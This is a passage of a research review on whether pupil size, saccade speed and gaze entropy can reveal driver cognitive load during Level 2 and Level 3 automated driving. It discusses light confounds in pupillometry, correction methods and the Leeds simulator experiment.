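# Pupil size, saccade speed and gaze entropy as signs of driver load and attention during automated driving

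## Why would a car need to know how hard its driver is thinking?

Many cars can now steer themselves and hold their speed on a motorway, but they still depend on a person who can take back control. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring systems, which use in-car cameras and software to estimate the driver's state. These systems can detect fairly well whether a driver has turned away or is closing her eyes. It is much harder to detect when a driver is facing forward with her eyes open but thinking about something else. Researchers have looked for signs of that state in several eye measurements, including pupil diameter, the speed of the eyes' rapid jumps (saccades), and gaze entropy, a measure from information theory of how widely and unpredictably a person looks around. Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators, and a good part of it from people driving manually, so it is often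 unclear how well it applies to automated cars on real roads.

### Automation levels, the takeover request and the time budget

Engineers and regulators describe automation by the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car does. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times, watching for hazards and automation failures. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel. BlueCruise users have covered a billion hands-free miles in five years, as Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

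In Level 3 automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver has no duty to watch the road and may do other things, but must remain available to take over on request, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of carmakers. The market for such cars is unsettled. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) covered Volkswagen's entry, while Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now and that driver assistance keeps taking on more of the driving. The Level 2 driver, who must supervise the car, therefore looks like the more pressing case for now.

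A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. Engineers call this a "request to intervene", which an older SAE International summary chart, *Automated driving*, defines as a notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. Level 2 drivers cannot count on getting one, because they are responsible for noticing when the automation has failed.

A driver is in the middle lane of a motorway at 70 mph, with a hands-free Level 2 system switched on. Her hands are in her lap and her eyes are on the car 25 metres ahead. She is also absorbed in a hands-free call with her brother about selling their mother's house, and is trying to remember what the second estate agent said. The car ahead brakes. A tone sounds, and a steering-wheel icon flashes red on the dashboard.

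Apart from the call, this scene comes from a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, which Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues describe in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*. The call is plausible too, as one driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* recalled listening to music or talking on the phone, forgetting to nudge the wheel, and hearing the car beep for a takeover.

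A driver's time budget is the time between the start of an event and the crash that follows if nobody acts. If two cars start at the same speed, and the one ahead slows at a constant rate *a* while the driver's car keeps its speed, the gap *d* between them closes after √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. With a gap of 25 m, the driver has 3 seconds if the car ahead brakes at 5.55 m/s² and 5 seconds if it brakes at 2 m/s². The Leeds experiment used both.

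In that time, according to a model by Zeeb and colleagues that Goodridge and colleagues summarise, the driver has to look at the road, get hands and feet to the controls, make sense of the scene, and then act. Moving the limbs and making sense of the scene can happen at the same time. In the Leeds simulator, drivers first pressed the brake about 1.16 seconds after the request in the 3-second events, so they had used more than a third of the available time before they began to slow the car. With 5 seconds available, they took slightly longer to brake, about 1.28 seconds, and steered more steadily afterwards. The standard deviation of their lane position over the next half minute was 25 cm, compared with 36 cm after the 3-second events.

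### Load, distraction, fatigue and readiness

The woman on the phone is already looking at the road and can reach the wheel quickly, but she may lack spare mental capacity. Cognitive load, which many papers call mental workload, is the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up. Cognitive distraction occurs when another mental task draws attention away from driving, even if the driver's eyes stay on the road. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, as Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gaze entropy metrics for mental workload estimation are heterogenous*, an earlier paper on the same Leeds drives. A phone call usually brings both, but a driver making their way through a crowded junction can have a high load without being distracted.

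Visual distraction is simpler because the driver's eyes leave the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes of Fords running BlueCruise, one of which is an extreme case. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, the Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. Its driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and one second looking at the road, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between.

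Fatigue is a loss of alertness from too little sleep, long hours or monotony, and it can set in even when a driver is watching the road and doing no other task. NTSB investigators typically trace a driver's inattention to distraction, fatigue, impairment or some combination of them.

Researchers worry about both too much and too little mental load. The argument about overload is that mental capacity is limited, so a driver who uses most of it on a phone call has little left for understanding why the car ahead has braked, and may take over late or badly. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much a purely mental task harms a takeover.

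The argument about underload is that supervising a machine that rarely fails is dull. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, describe a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues in which people had to press a button only when a stopped vehicle posed a danger. Drivers using partial automation gave more false alarms over time and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones, while manual drivers showed no such change. Minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, and supervising drivers also pick up their phones. Underload may therefore lead directly to overload, and a dull stretch of road could be why the woman rang her brother.

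In their own experiment, Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 volunteers drive a simulator manually and with Level 2 automation, then gave them a surprise memory test about the billboards along the route. With the automation on, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later. The researchers suspect that drivers had shifted their attention from supervising the car to the roadside.

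Goodridge and colleagues conclude that a moderate load is best for a driver who may have to take over. The limits of the moderate range are much less clear and presumably differ between people.

Driver readiness is the likelihood that a driver would take over successfully if the request came now. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers estimate its parts. Physical readiness (called "motoric" in the papers) depends on whether the driver's head faces the right way and whether their hands and feet can reach the controls. Cognitive readiness depends on whether the driver has enough free capacity to notice and process what matters. A hands-free system lowers physical readiness by design because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A phone call reduces cognitive readiness, and its effects are much less visible to a camera.

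### Why gaze direction cannot settle the question

The obvious thing to monitor is where the driver looks. In the crashes that the NTSB investigated, Ford's system treated a driver as distracted after more than five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In the San Antonio crash, each brief glance forward restarted the count.

The second crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, exposed a different weakness. The camera system logged the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before she hit a stationary car at about 72 mph, yet she neither braked nor steered. She was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. When investigators later had a person in the same model of car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield".

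A better-placed camera might fix that geometric fault, but it would not help with drivers who look at the road and fail to take it in. Jalal Eddine and colleagues borrowed their billboard test from a simulator study of manual driving by Strayer and colleagues, which compared people driving with and without a phone conversation. Drivers were equally likely to look at a billboard in both conditions, but they recognised fewer billboards after the phone drives. They had looked at some billboards without registering them, at least not well enough to remember them. Memory is an indirect test, since a driver might see a brake light, react and forget it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that looking is the same as attending.

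*Automation Expectation Mismatch (2018)* reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation in real cars. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The paper attributes these crashes to the drivers' expectations, since they did not understand that they needed to act. This counts against relying on gaze direction, but it also suggests caution about using cognitive load instead, because a relaxed driver with spare capacity who trusts the car to stop would pass a test of load and still crash.

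Automation also weakens the link between where drivers look and how they steer. In manual driving, gaze guides the hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how this link breaks down once the car does the steering. This is one reason to be careful about applying eye-movement findings from manual driving to automated driving.

Pupil size, saccade speed and gaze entropy could be useful measures because they might change with mental effort even when the driver's gaze stays on the road ahead.

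### The three signals

A person looking at a road scene rests their gaze on one place for a moment, then moves it quickly to another. The pause is called a fixation, and the quick eye movement between fixations is called a saccade. Researchers have to decide how short a pause can be and still count as a fixation. Jalal Eddine and colleagues set the minimum at 150 milliseconds.

The pupil narrows in bright light and widens in dim light. It also widens slightly with mental effort, but this change is hard to separate from the much larger one caused by light.

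Larger saccades last longer and reach higher peak speeds, a relation researchers call the main sequence. A change in the driver's state might make saccades faster or slower than expected for their size.

Stationary gaze entropy measures how evenly fixations are spread over the scene, so it is low when a driver stares at one patch of road. Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the location of the next fixation is, given the current one, so it is low when the driver's eyes follow a routine, such as alternating between the road and the mirror.

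### How experimenters create load and check it

To test whether any of these signals changes with cognitive load, experimenters first have to create that load. They often use the 2-back task, in which the driver hears a string of digits and each time says aloud the one that came two steps earlier. If the string is 4, 7, 1, 9, she says "4" on hearing the 1 and "7" on hearing the 9, while remembering the 1 and the 9 for her next two answers. The Leeds group chose this task because it doesn't occupy the eyes or hands, so a change in eye movements should come from the mental work rather than from glancing at a screen.

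The digit task is more relentless than the phone call it stands in for, because a conversation has pauses and a driver can stop talking when traffic gets heavy. The task also does not load everyone equally. In the Leeds drives, people gave the right digit 71% of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 37% to 91%, and older drivers tended to do worse. Someone who scored 37% may have been trying as hard as they could or may have mostly given up, which would mean very different loads.

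One way to check drivers' mental load is to ask them. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. In the Leeds experiment, the average rating of mental demand doubled, from about 39 after the drive without the 2-back task to about 79 after the drive with it, so the task clearly felt hard. But one rating for a 35-minute drive cannot show how load rose and fell along the way, and comparing no task with a hard task does not test the moderate loads of ordinary life.

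The detection response task measures a driver's load throughout a drive. The driver responds, usually by pressing a button, each time a prompt such as a light or a vibration on the skin appears, and slower responses indicate higher load. In automated driving, however, a slow response can also come from boredom. Biondi and colleagues, in a study cited by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, found that performance on the task declined more steeply over time with partial automation than in manual driving, which suggests fading vigilance.

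Even if the load is real, an eye signal that changes with it must still pass two separate tests set by Goodridge and colleagues. The signal is valid if it changes with the state of interest, and reliable, as they use the word, if it does so in most people. (Elsewhere in psychology, "reliability" often refers to whether repeated measurements agree.) They argue that research on eye signals has relied too heavily on average differences, which bear on validity but can hide poor reliability. For example, if ten drivers do the 2-back task and the signal falls by 5 units in six of them but rises by 2 in the other four, the average falls by 2.2 units. With enough drivers like these, that fall would be statistically significant. Yet an alarm triggered by a falling signal would miss the load in four drivers out of ten, and the carmaker might not be able to tell in advance which four.

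## What makes the pupil change size, and can mental effort be separated from light?

Psychologists have used pupil diameter to measure mental effort since the 1960s. It works well in a laboratory with steady lighting but is much harder to use in a car, because the light reaching the driver's eyes keeps changing.

### Two muscles and a link to arousal

The pupil is a hole in the iris, and two muscles set its size. The sphincter forms a ring around the hole and narrows it by contracting, while the dilator's fibres run outwards like the spokes of a wheel and contract to widen it. The pupil can therefore widen because the dilator pulls harder or because the sphincter relaxes.

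According to Vintila, Kübler and Kasneci (2017), in *Pupil response as an indicator of hazard perception during simulator driving*, light acts mainly through the sphincter and mental states through the dilator. The two effects probably overlap, because during mental work the brain also seems to inhibit the nerve pathway that tightens the sphincter, which also produces the light reflex. If the effects were fully separate, widening from dimmer light and widening from mental effort should differ in speed and shape, and software could tell them apart.

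Mental effort affects the iris as part of a wider change in arousal, the brain's general level of activation. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, point to the close relationship between pupil size and the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline across much of the brain. Physiologists are still working out how much the locus coeruleus controls the pupil and how much other regions do. Arousal has many causes besides mental effort, which is a problem for carmakers. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists emotion, sleep loss, caffeine and alcohol among the things that change pupil size, and adds that boredom can shrink it.

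Tonic pupil size is the slowly changing baseline diameter, and phasic change is the brief dilation that follows an event. According to Vintila and colleagues, the phasic response begins after 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, peaks between 0.5 and 1 second, and lasts about 2 seconds in total. The woman's phone call with her brother should raise her tonic pupil size for minutes at a time, and the takeover tone should add a phasic dilation.

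Part of that second dilation would have little to do with load. A sudden or unexpected stimulus sets off an orienting response, in which attention shifts to the stimulus and the pupil briefly widens, even when the person has no task. So a dilation just after an alarm may show only that the driver heard it.

When a person looks from something distant to something close, the eyes turn inward, the lenses refocus and the pupils constrict, which is called the near response. A glance from the road to the dashboard may therefore shrink a driver's pupils, though the dashboard's brightness also makes them larger or smaller.

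### Multiplication in the laboratory

In 1964 Hess and Polt reported that people's pupils widened while they did mental arithmetic. They filmed the eye at one or two frames a second and measured the pupil by hand in every frame. Kahneman and Beatty followed in 1966 with work on pupil size during memory tasks. In 1978 Ahern found that pupils widened more during harder multiplications, and Klingner found the same in 2010 with a camera that did not need a chin rest.

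Marquart and de Winter (2015), in *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, repeated the multiplication experiment with 30 people, who each did 15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard problems. Two numbers appeared on a screen one after the other, and the person then had ten seconds to multiply them. Compared with just before each problem, the pupil nine seconds into the calculation was 0.19 mm narrower for easy problems, 0.14 mm narrower for medium ones and 0.14 mm wider for hard ones.

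The 0.33 mm difference in pupil size between easy and hard problems was 1.95 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. For the overall NASA-TLX score, from a questionnaire participants filled in after each set, the ratio was 1.91. Marquart and de Winter conclude that pupil measurements can be as valid as the questionnaire. That seems right for easy versus hard problems, but pupil size was worse at separating easy problems from medium ones. The effect size for that comparison was at most 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the questionnaire, and drivers probably face moderate loads most often.

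The conditions were also close to ideal. The participants were mostly men, with an average age of 23, and none wore glasses or contact lenses. They rested their chins on a support, kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and tried not to blink, in a room without daylight. Even so, Marquart and de Winter discarded 225 of the 1,350 trials because too much of the pupil recording was missing or poor.

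### From eye images to a dilation

In each image, the eye tracker fitted an ellipse to the edge of the pupil and took its longest axis as the diameter. In this experiment it recorded 120 diameters a second. Researchers then clean these measurements in several steps.

Researchers remove blinks first. A partly closed eyelid covers some of the pupil, so the tracker may record too small a diameter just before and after the eye shuts. Vintila and colleagues therefore deleted two extra samples on each side of every blink. As a simpler example, suppose the readings are 4.00, 3.60, missing, missing, 3.70 and 4.10 mm. Deleting one extra sample on each side removes 3.60 and 3.70 and leaves four gaps, which linear interpolation fills with the evenly spaced values 4.02, 4.04, 4.06 and 4.08 mm.

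Smoothing then removes jitter too fast to reflect mental activity. Meethal, Paas and colleagues (2024), in *CALM*, a laboratory study of load measurement in light and darkness, filtered out fluctuations faster than about four per second. (Marquart and de Winter relied on interpolation and averaging.)

Marquart and de Winter then averaged the pupil diameter over the last 0.4 seconds before each problem and subtracted this baseline from every later value in the trial. If the baseline is 4.0 mm and the pupil reaches 4.2 mm, the dilation is 0.2 mm, or 5%. Finally, they averaged each person's trials of the same difficulty, so that random fluctuations partly cancelled out.

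Subtracting a baseline makes people with naturally large and small pupils comparable and removes slow drift, but it can also remove part of the effect of mental effort. In the hard set, people began each problem with pupils about 0.10 mm wider than in the easy set, probably because they had not fully recovered from the previous problem. Late in the calculation, the difference between hard and easy problems was 0.43 mm in absolute diameter but only 0.33 mm after baseline correction. A long phone call would make this worse. After ten minutes of talking, a driver's recent baseline already includes the effect of the call, so software that subtracts it would remove much of that effect. The software also cannot average fifteen repeats of the same moment in a drive.

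### How far light moves the pupil

Mental work usually widens the pupils by 0.1 to 0.5 mm, according to *A Model Relating Pupil Diameter to Mental Workload and Lighting Conditions* (Pfleging, Fekety and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a driver's pupils measure 4.0 mm, and a hard question widens them to 4.2 mm. The car then comes out from under a bridge, and the brighter light narrows her pupils by 0.8 mm, to 3.4 mm. They are now 15% smaller than at the start, although she is thinking harder.

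Software could isolate the effect of the question if it had an exact estimate of the effect of the light. Light alone would have shrunk the pupils from 4.0 to 3.2 mm, so the extra 0.2 mm in the measured 3.4 mm must come from something else. If the software underestimated the light effect by a quarter, at 0.6 mm, it would predict 3.4 mm and detect no extra load. If it overestimated the effect by a quarter, at 1.0 mm, it would predict 3.0 mm and calculate a dilation of 0.4 mm, twice the true one.

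Larger changes in light require a more accurate estimate of the pupil's light reflex. Yilmaz, Karadeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Cognitive Load From Visual Reflexes*, measured an average light reflex of 1.52 mm across 22 sessions in a virtual-reality headset. A 13% error in estimating that reflex would hide a dilation of 0.2 mm.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects of light and effort add up. Pfleging and colleagues analysed data from 20 people that bear on this assumption. The participants sat in a white-walled cubicle in a windowless room, looked at a small cross and did the 2-back task or an easier version, repeating either each digit at once (0-back) or the previous digit (1-back). The lighting came from one, two or three studio lamps, or from three lamps plus a large television showing a grey image at 25%, 50% or 75% brightness. The table gives the average diameter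 of the left pupil and how much it widened from the easiest task to the hardest.

| Lighting | Light at the forehead (lux) | 0-back (mm) | 2-back (mm) | Widening (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp | 134 | 3.889 | 4.210 | 0.321 |
| Two lamps | 248 | 3.406 | 3.742 | 0.336 |
| Three lamps | 387 | 3.139 | 3.328 | 0.189 |
| Television at 25% | 255 | 3.719 | 4.100 | 0.381 |
| Television at 50% | 308 | 3.086 | 3.318 | 0.232 |
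| Television at 75% | 365 | 2.903 | 3.099 | 0.196 |

On average, the pupil widened with load in all six conditions, but with the television at 75% it widened only about half as much as at 25%. The same dilation can therefore reflect different amounts of effort in different light.

Other experiments disagree about the direction of this interaction. *The effects of light level and signal to noise ratio* (2024) found that brighter light made dilations smaller and less sensitive to the effort of listening to speech in noise. In *Impact of light on task-evoked pupil responses during cognitive tasks* (2023), brighter light produced a smaller sustained pupil but a stronger response to sounds. Over a wide range of light levels, effort seems to affect pupil size most in dim and moderate light, though people differ a good deal, and for some the effect is about the same at every level.

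The table also suggests that a light sensor on the dashboard would not be enough to correct for the effect of light. Nearly the same amount of light reached the participants' foreheads with two lamps (248 lux) as with the television at 25% (255 lux). Yet their pupil size in the 0-back task differed by 0.31 mm between the two conditions, about as much as the 2-back task added. Pupil size depends on the brightness of what the person is looking at as well as the amount of light reaching the face.

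The colour of light also affects pupil size. Some cells in the retina contain melanopsin, a pigment that responds most strongly to bluish light, and these cells help control the pupil. *Selective activation of ipRGC modulates working memory performance* reports smaller pupils during both the 1-back and 2-back tasks under light that strongly stimulated these cells. A brightness measurement that ignores colour would miss this effect.

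### Predicting the light response and subtracting it

The most direct way to separate mental effort from light is to predict the pupil's response to light and attribute the remaining change in size to effort. Palinko and Kun (2011) tried this in a driving simulator in *Exploring the Influence of Light and Cognitive Load on Pupil Diameter*. They used one task that changed only the light, one that changed only the mental load and one that changed both, and built a predictor of the pupil's response to light. Pfleging and colleagues, including Kun, later noted that the predictor's parameters had been set by hand to fit a small part of the data and that it had not been tested systematically on the rest. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the method is workable, but weaker evidence that it is accurate.

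Pfleging and colleagues used a full dataset to evaluate their model, which describes a person's pupil diameter as the sum of a light part and a task part. They calculated the light part as the person's average diameter over all three memory tasks in a given lighting condition, and subtracted it from the measured diameter to get the task part. One participant's pupil averaged almost the same diameter during the 0-back task with the television at 25% (3.484 mm) and the 1-back task with two lamps (3.496 mm). After subtraction, the values were −0.188 mm and 0.005 mm, and the model assigned both to the right task.

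To classify a measurement, the researchers compared the task part with two thresholds. They set the thresholds using data from 15 participants at a time and tested them on the other five. The model classified the task correctly 75% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

That figure would be hard to reproduce in a car. The researchers estimated the part of pupil size due to light from the same person's pupil, in the same light, at three known levels of load. A carmaker would need recordings of each driver under easy, medium and hard conditions in every kind of light they might drive in. The researchers also kept the light constant through each 30-second trial and gave participants' eyes two and a half minutes to adjust after any change.

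The pupil reaches its narrowest within about a second and a half after the light brightens, but it can take 10 to 30 seconds to open fully after the light dims. When a driver enters a tunnel, their pupils may widen slowly for the first half minute, which could look much like a growing mental load. A predictor for real roads would have to model this delay as well as the pupil's final size.

Researchers can separate mental effort from light more easily in virtual reality. *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients With Alcohol Dependence* describes a commercial algorithm that combines the brightness of the displayed image with models of the light reflex and its delay. Yilmaz and colleagues avoided having to correct for light by keeping the brightness constant and changing the mental load only through sound. Both approaches depend on a headset whose software generates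 everything the wearer sees, whereas a car's software would have to measure the outside scene as it went by.

### Measuring brightness where the driver looks

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Estimating Cognitive Load under Varying Light Intensity*, Smit (2020) tried to measure the light that affects the eye. The data came from 54 people who manually drove behind another car in a Porsche driving simulator, sometimes while also doing a 1-back or 2-back task. They wore eye trackers with a forward-facing camera.

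Smit placed 11 rings around the point where the person was looking, out to 15 degrees from the line of sight, and weighted each ring's brightness by its area and by how strongly the eye senses light at that distance from the centre of gaze. The ring from 5 to 7.5 degrees has a weight of 0.28, so a rise of 100 in its brightness, on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, raises the overall brightness by 28. The disc within half a degree of the gaze point has a weight of 0.005, so the same rise there, say from a distant brake light, raises the overall brightness by only 0.5.

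Smit then cut the recordings into six-second clips and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell the three conditions apart. It was right 74.8% of the time with pupil and eyelid measures alone and 85.9% of the time with the brightness measures added, which looks like a large gain.

These figures depend on how Smit divided the clips. He sorted them at random into training and test sets, so the classifier had usually learned from other clips of the same person doing the same task. When he tested it on people who were not in the training set, accuracy fell to 35.4% with the brightness measures and 35.2% without them. Guessing would give 33.3%. Smit suggests that the classifier had relied on differences between people, such as their natural pupil size.

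The brightness measure may also have helped the classifier detect the memory task directly, rather than by correcting pupil size for light. Without the task, people looked left at overtaking traffic more often, which brought the dark frame of the cockpit into view, while during the task their gaze stayed nearer the centre. Partly for this reason, the measured brightness was 9% lower without the task, and the classifier could have learned from that difference.

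Smit's method needs a camera that moves with the driver's head. A production car with a camera fixed to the dashboard would also need at least one camera pointing at the road and a way to work out which part of the scene the driver was looking at. The simulator also never exposed drivers to very dark or very bright conditions.

### Filtering noise and working around the reflex

*Model-Based Estimation of Mental Workload in Drivers Using Pupil Size Measurements* (Pillai, Balasingam and Biondi, 2023) estimates workload from pupil size without measuring light. The researchers used an inexpensive eye tracker to record 16 people in a simulator during plain driving, a 0-back task and a 2-back task. The drivers also did a detection response task in each condition. The researchers averaged the pupil data over two-second blocks and applied a Kalman filter, which predicts the next diameter from the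 present diameter and its rate of change, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. It moves the prediction less if the designer expects noisier measurements.

They judged success by dividing the difference between the average diameters in two conditions by the larger of the two standard deviations, and expressed this ratio in decibels. For plain driving against the 2-back task, the raw data gave −6.3 decibels, meaning the averages were about half a standard deviation apart. After the researchers rescaled each person's data against that person's plain drive, the gap was 1.1 standard deviations. Adding the Kalman filter increased the gap to 2.3 standard deviations. A simple moving average did not improve the separation.

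Some of that gain may come from discarding bad recordings, since the last figure covers only 13 drivers. A larger doubt is that Pillai and colleagues treat sudden changes in light, such as shadows in traffic, as fast noise that averaging removes, but they did not vary the lighting to check this. Averaging might well remove the effect of a half-second shadow. But a tunnel or a bank of cloud lasts much longer than two seconds, and the filter would pass the resulting change in pupil size just as it passes a change caused by load. The method usefully reduces noise, but it cannot separate slow effects of light from those of mental effort.

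*A comparison of methods for mitigating within-task luminance change* (Wong, Epps and Chen, 2020) tested ways of working around the light reflex in the laboratory. Participants did a spoken digit-memory task while a large monitor changed in brightness. Average pupil diameter, with no correction for the reflex, classified mental load correctly 58% of the time. Excluding the affected data and compensating for the light each improved accuracy. The most accurate method, at 70%, used the reflex itself to classify load, because the course of the pupil's response to a change in light varied with load.

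Examining the pupil's light reflex works best when the light changes at known moments and by known amounts. On a road the changes overlap and vary in size, so the software would rarely have a clean reflex to examine. Excluding the affected data might leave little to analyse on a tree-lined road in sunshine.

*Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) planned to combine pupil size with brain recordings in a space-shooting game, but dropped the pupil data because explosions, beams and moving backgrounds caused strong light reflexes. The pupil also responded too slowly to tie a response to one object when a player looked at several in quick succession. Both problems would probably arise with a driver in city traffic at night.

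### Frequency measures

Another group of methods uses the speed of pupil changes, without measuring the light. The pupil is never quite still, and researchers hope that light causes mostly slow changes while mental effort adds small, quick ones. If so, software could count the quick changes and ignore the slow ones.

The best-known measure of this kind is the Index of Cognitive Activity, which Sandra Marshall patented in 2000. The software slides wavelets, which are short wave-shaped templates of different lengths, along the pupil recording to find where each one fits. Long templates detect slow changes and short ones detect fast changes. The index reflects how often rapid dilations occur. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot fully check it.

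The Index of Pupillary Activity is an open alternative. It removes the data around blinks, applies wavelets, discards fluctuations below a threshold and counts the remaining peaks (Jayawardena, Jayawardana and Gwizdka, 2025, *Measuring Mental Effort in Real Time Using Pupillometry*). A later version, the Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity, compares very slow changes in pupil size with somewhat faster ones. It falls as load rises because the faster changes grow.

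The evidence that these measures resist light is mixed, and the more recent tests are mostly discouraging. *Frequency analysis of a task-evoked pupillary response* reports an experiment in which 22 people did a short-term memory task under different screen brightnesses, and presents its frequency measure as independent of luminance. But Czerniak, Schierhorst and colleagues found that the Index of Cognitive Activity seldom picked up slight changes in difficulty and was probably sensitive to steady screen light. In later tests during mental arithmetic and under different screen brightnesses, neither that index nor the Index of Pupillary Activity separated the levels of difficulty, and both changed with brightness, although they were designed to track mental effort and not light.

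Meethal and colleagues tested the problem under conditions closer to those a carmaker would face. Ten people rested or did a 1-back or 2-back task, once at 210 lux and once in near darkness at 1 lux. A classifier trained on pupil data from the lit room was 79% accurate there but 47% accurate in the dark. Including the Index of Pupillary Activity among its inputs did not prevent this drop, though the index itself may not be at fault, because the inputs also included plain pupil diameter, which may have misled the classifier. Adding heart-rate variability, which does not depend on light, raised accuracy to between 92% and 96% in the lit room but only to between 48% and 51% in the dark. Training on both lighting conditions raised the pupil-only classifier's accuracy in the dark to 74%. A carmaker could do the same, but it would need training data from a much wider range of light than these two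 levels.

The newest of these indices, RIPA2, runs in real time. Jayawardena and colleagues built it after finding a fault in their earlier version. Pupil changes linked to thinking mostly occur below 4 cycles per second, but the earlier filters had cut-offs at about 80 and 340 cycles per second, so the index may have been picking up noise. In a memory test, it had rated the 2-back task as the least demanding of four levels. RIPA2 instead compares pupil changes below about 0.3 cycles per second with changes of up to 4 cycles per second. It rose with difficulty up to the 2-back task and dipped slightly at 3-back, perhaps because some people gave up. It also averaged 0.122 when people made decisions using web searches and 0.098 when they looked up facts, a consistent but small difference.

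Both tests varied the difficulty of the task but not the lighting, so RIPA2's resistance to light is still mostly expected from its design. Its readings are also delayed. The longer of its two filters spans 973 samples at 300 samples a second, or 3.2 seconds, and its output corresponds to the centre of that span, so each reading is at least 1.6 seconds old. That delay is acceptable for judging whether a driver has been under load for some time, but it is more than half of a 3-second time budget.

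On a road, fast changes in light could cause pupil changes that look like mental effort. If a low sun shines through roadside trees spaced 10 metres apart, a driver travelling at 70 mph (about 31 metres a second) sees about three flashes of light a second. Any pupil response at that rate falls within the frequency range that RIPA2 uses to measure mental effort.

Vintila and colleagues used wavelets more narrowly, to find the phasic dilation that follows a hazard. In a Mercedes-Benz simulator, 31 people drove for about 40 minutes and met nine hazards. Pupil size peaked at the hazards, but it also peaked so often at other times that a simple threshold could not pick out the hazard peaks, and the researchers had to train a classifier on the shape of each peak. They note that light changed less quickly and less strongly in the simulator than on a real road.

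### Evidence from real roads

All the correction methods described above come from laboratories and simulators. Jayawardena and colleagues still list driving simulation as future work, and in the 2026 virtual reality studies the light was either held constant or known exactly.

*Revisiting Interactions of Multiple Driver States in Heterogenous Population and Cognitive Tasks* (2024) reports that Recarte and Nunes found larger pupils when people driving on real roads also did mental tasks. Vintila and colleagues discuss a similar finding, in which pupils widened with mental load even as daylight varied. But they stress that the effect emerged only after researchers had averaged a large amount of data, and that such a difference does not mean anyone could classify a single trial. Averaging over many drives lets the effects of sunshine and shade cancel out, but a driver monitoring system would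 have to judge one driver within seconds, in whatever light there was.

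## Does pupil size track load during automated driving?

Pupil size rises with cognitive load when people supervise a Level 2 car, at least on average and in a simulator with steady lighting. The clearest evidence comes from one University of Leeds experiment in which a memory task widened drivers' pupils by about 0.3 mm. It is less clear whether automation itself changes pupil size, and a test on a real motorway gave only weak evidence either way.

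### The Leeds hands-off experiment

Goodridge and colleagues recruited 41 people and excluded three who had not followed the instructions or whose eyes the camera had not recorded properly. That left 22 men and 16 women aged 22 to 65, all regular drivers. They sat in a Jaguar cab inside a dome with a 300-degree view of a three-lane motorway, on a platform that imitated a car's motion. A driver-facing infrared camera measured their pupils 60 times a second. Seeing Machines, which makes the camera, and Toyota both employ some of the paper's authors. The simulated daylight stayed constant, which removed much of the effect of changing light on pupil size.

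Each person completed two drives of about 35 minutes, one with the 2-back task and one without, in an order that varied from person to person. Each drive had ten rounds. In each round, the person drove manually for 30 seconds, supervised the automation for about two minutes with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and then heard a takeover request. In four rounds the car ahead braked, twice with a time budget of 3 seconds and twice with 5 seconds. The other six takeovers were routine. Two had no car ahead, and in four the car ahead kept its speed, so drivers could not assume that a car ahead meant an emergency. In the 2-back drive, the car's speakers played the digits while the automation was on, and the task stopped when the takeover request sounded. Drivers rated this drive about twice as mentally demanding as the other.

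The Leeds group has written at least three papers on these drives, covering takeover performance, gaze entropy and pupil size. The pupil paper cites the other two for the drivers' 2-back scores and ratings, and it lists the same ethics approval number and the same 38 drivers as Goodridge and colleagues' gaze entropy paper. If pupil size and gaze entropy both change with load in these papers, the two results are not independent replications, because they come from one group of people doing one task. Any peculiarity of the sample, which was drawn from a university's pool of volunteers, would affect both.

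### Average diameter with and without the memory task

Goodridge and colleagues calculated the mean pupil diameter for each two-minute stretch of hands-off driving. With no car ahead, it was 3.833 mm without the 2-back task and 4.118 mm with it, an increase of 0.285 mm, or about 7%. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true average increase is between roughly 0.19 and 0.37 mm. Pfleging and colleagues found a similar increase when people did the same task in a laboratory cubicle, so supervising an automated car does not seem to hide the effect. A car in front widened the pupils by only about 0.03 mm, and the true effect may be zero.

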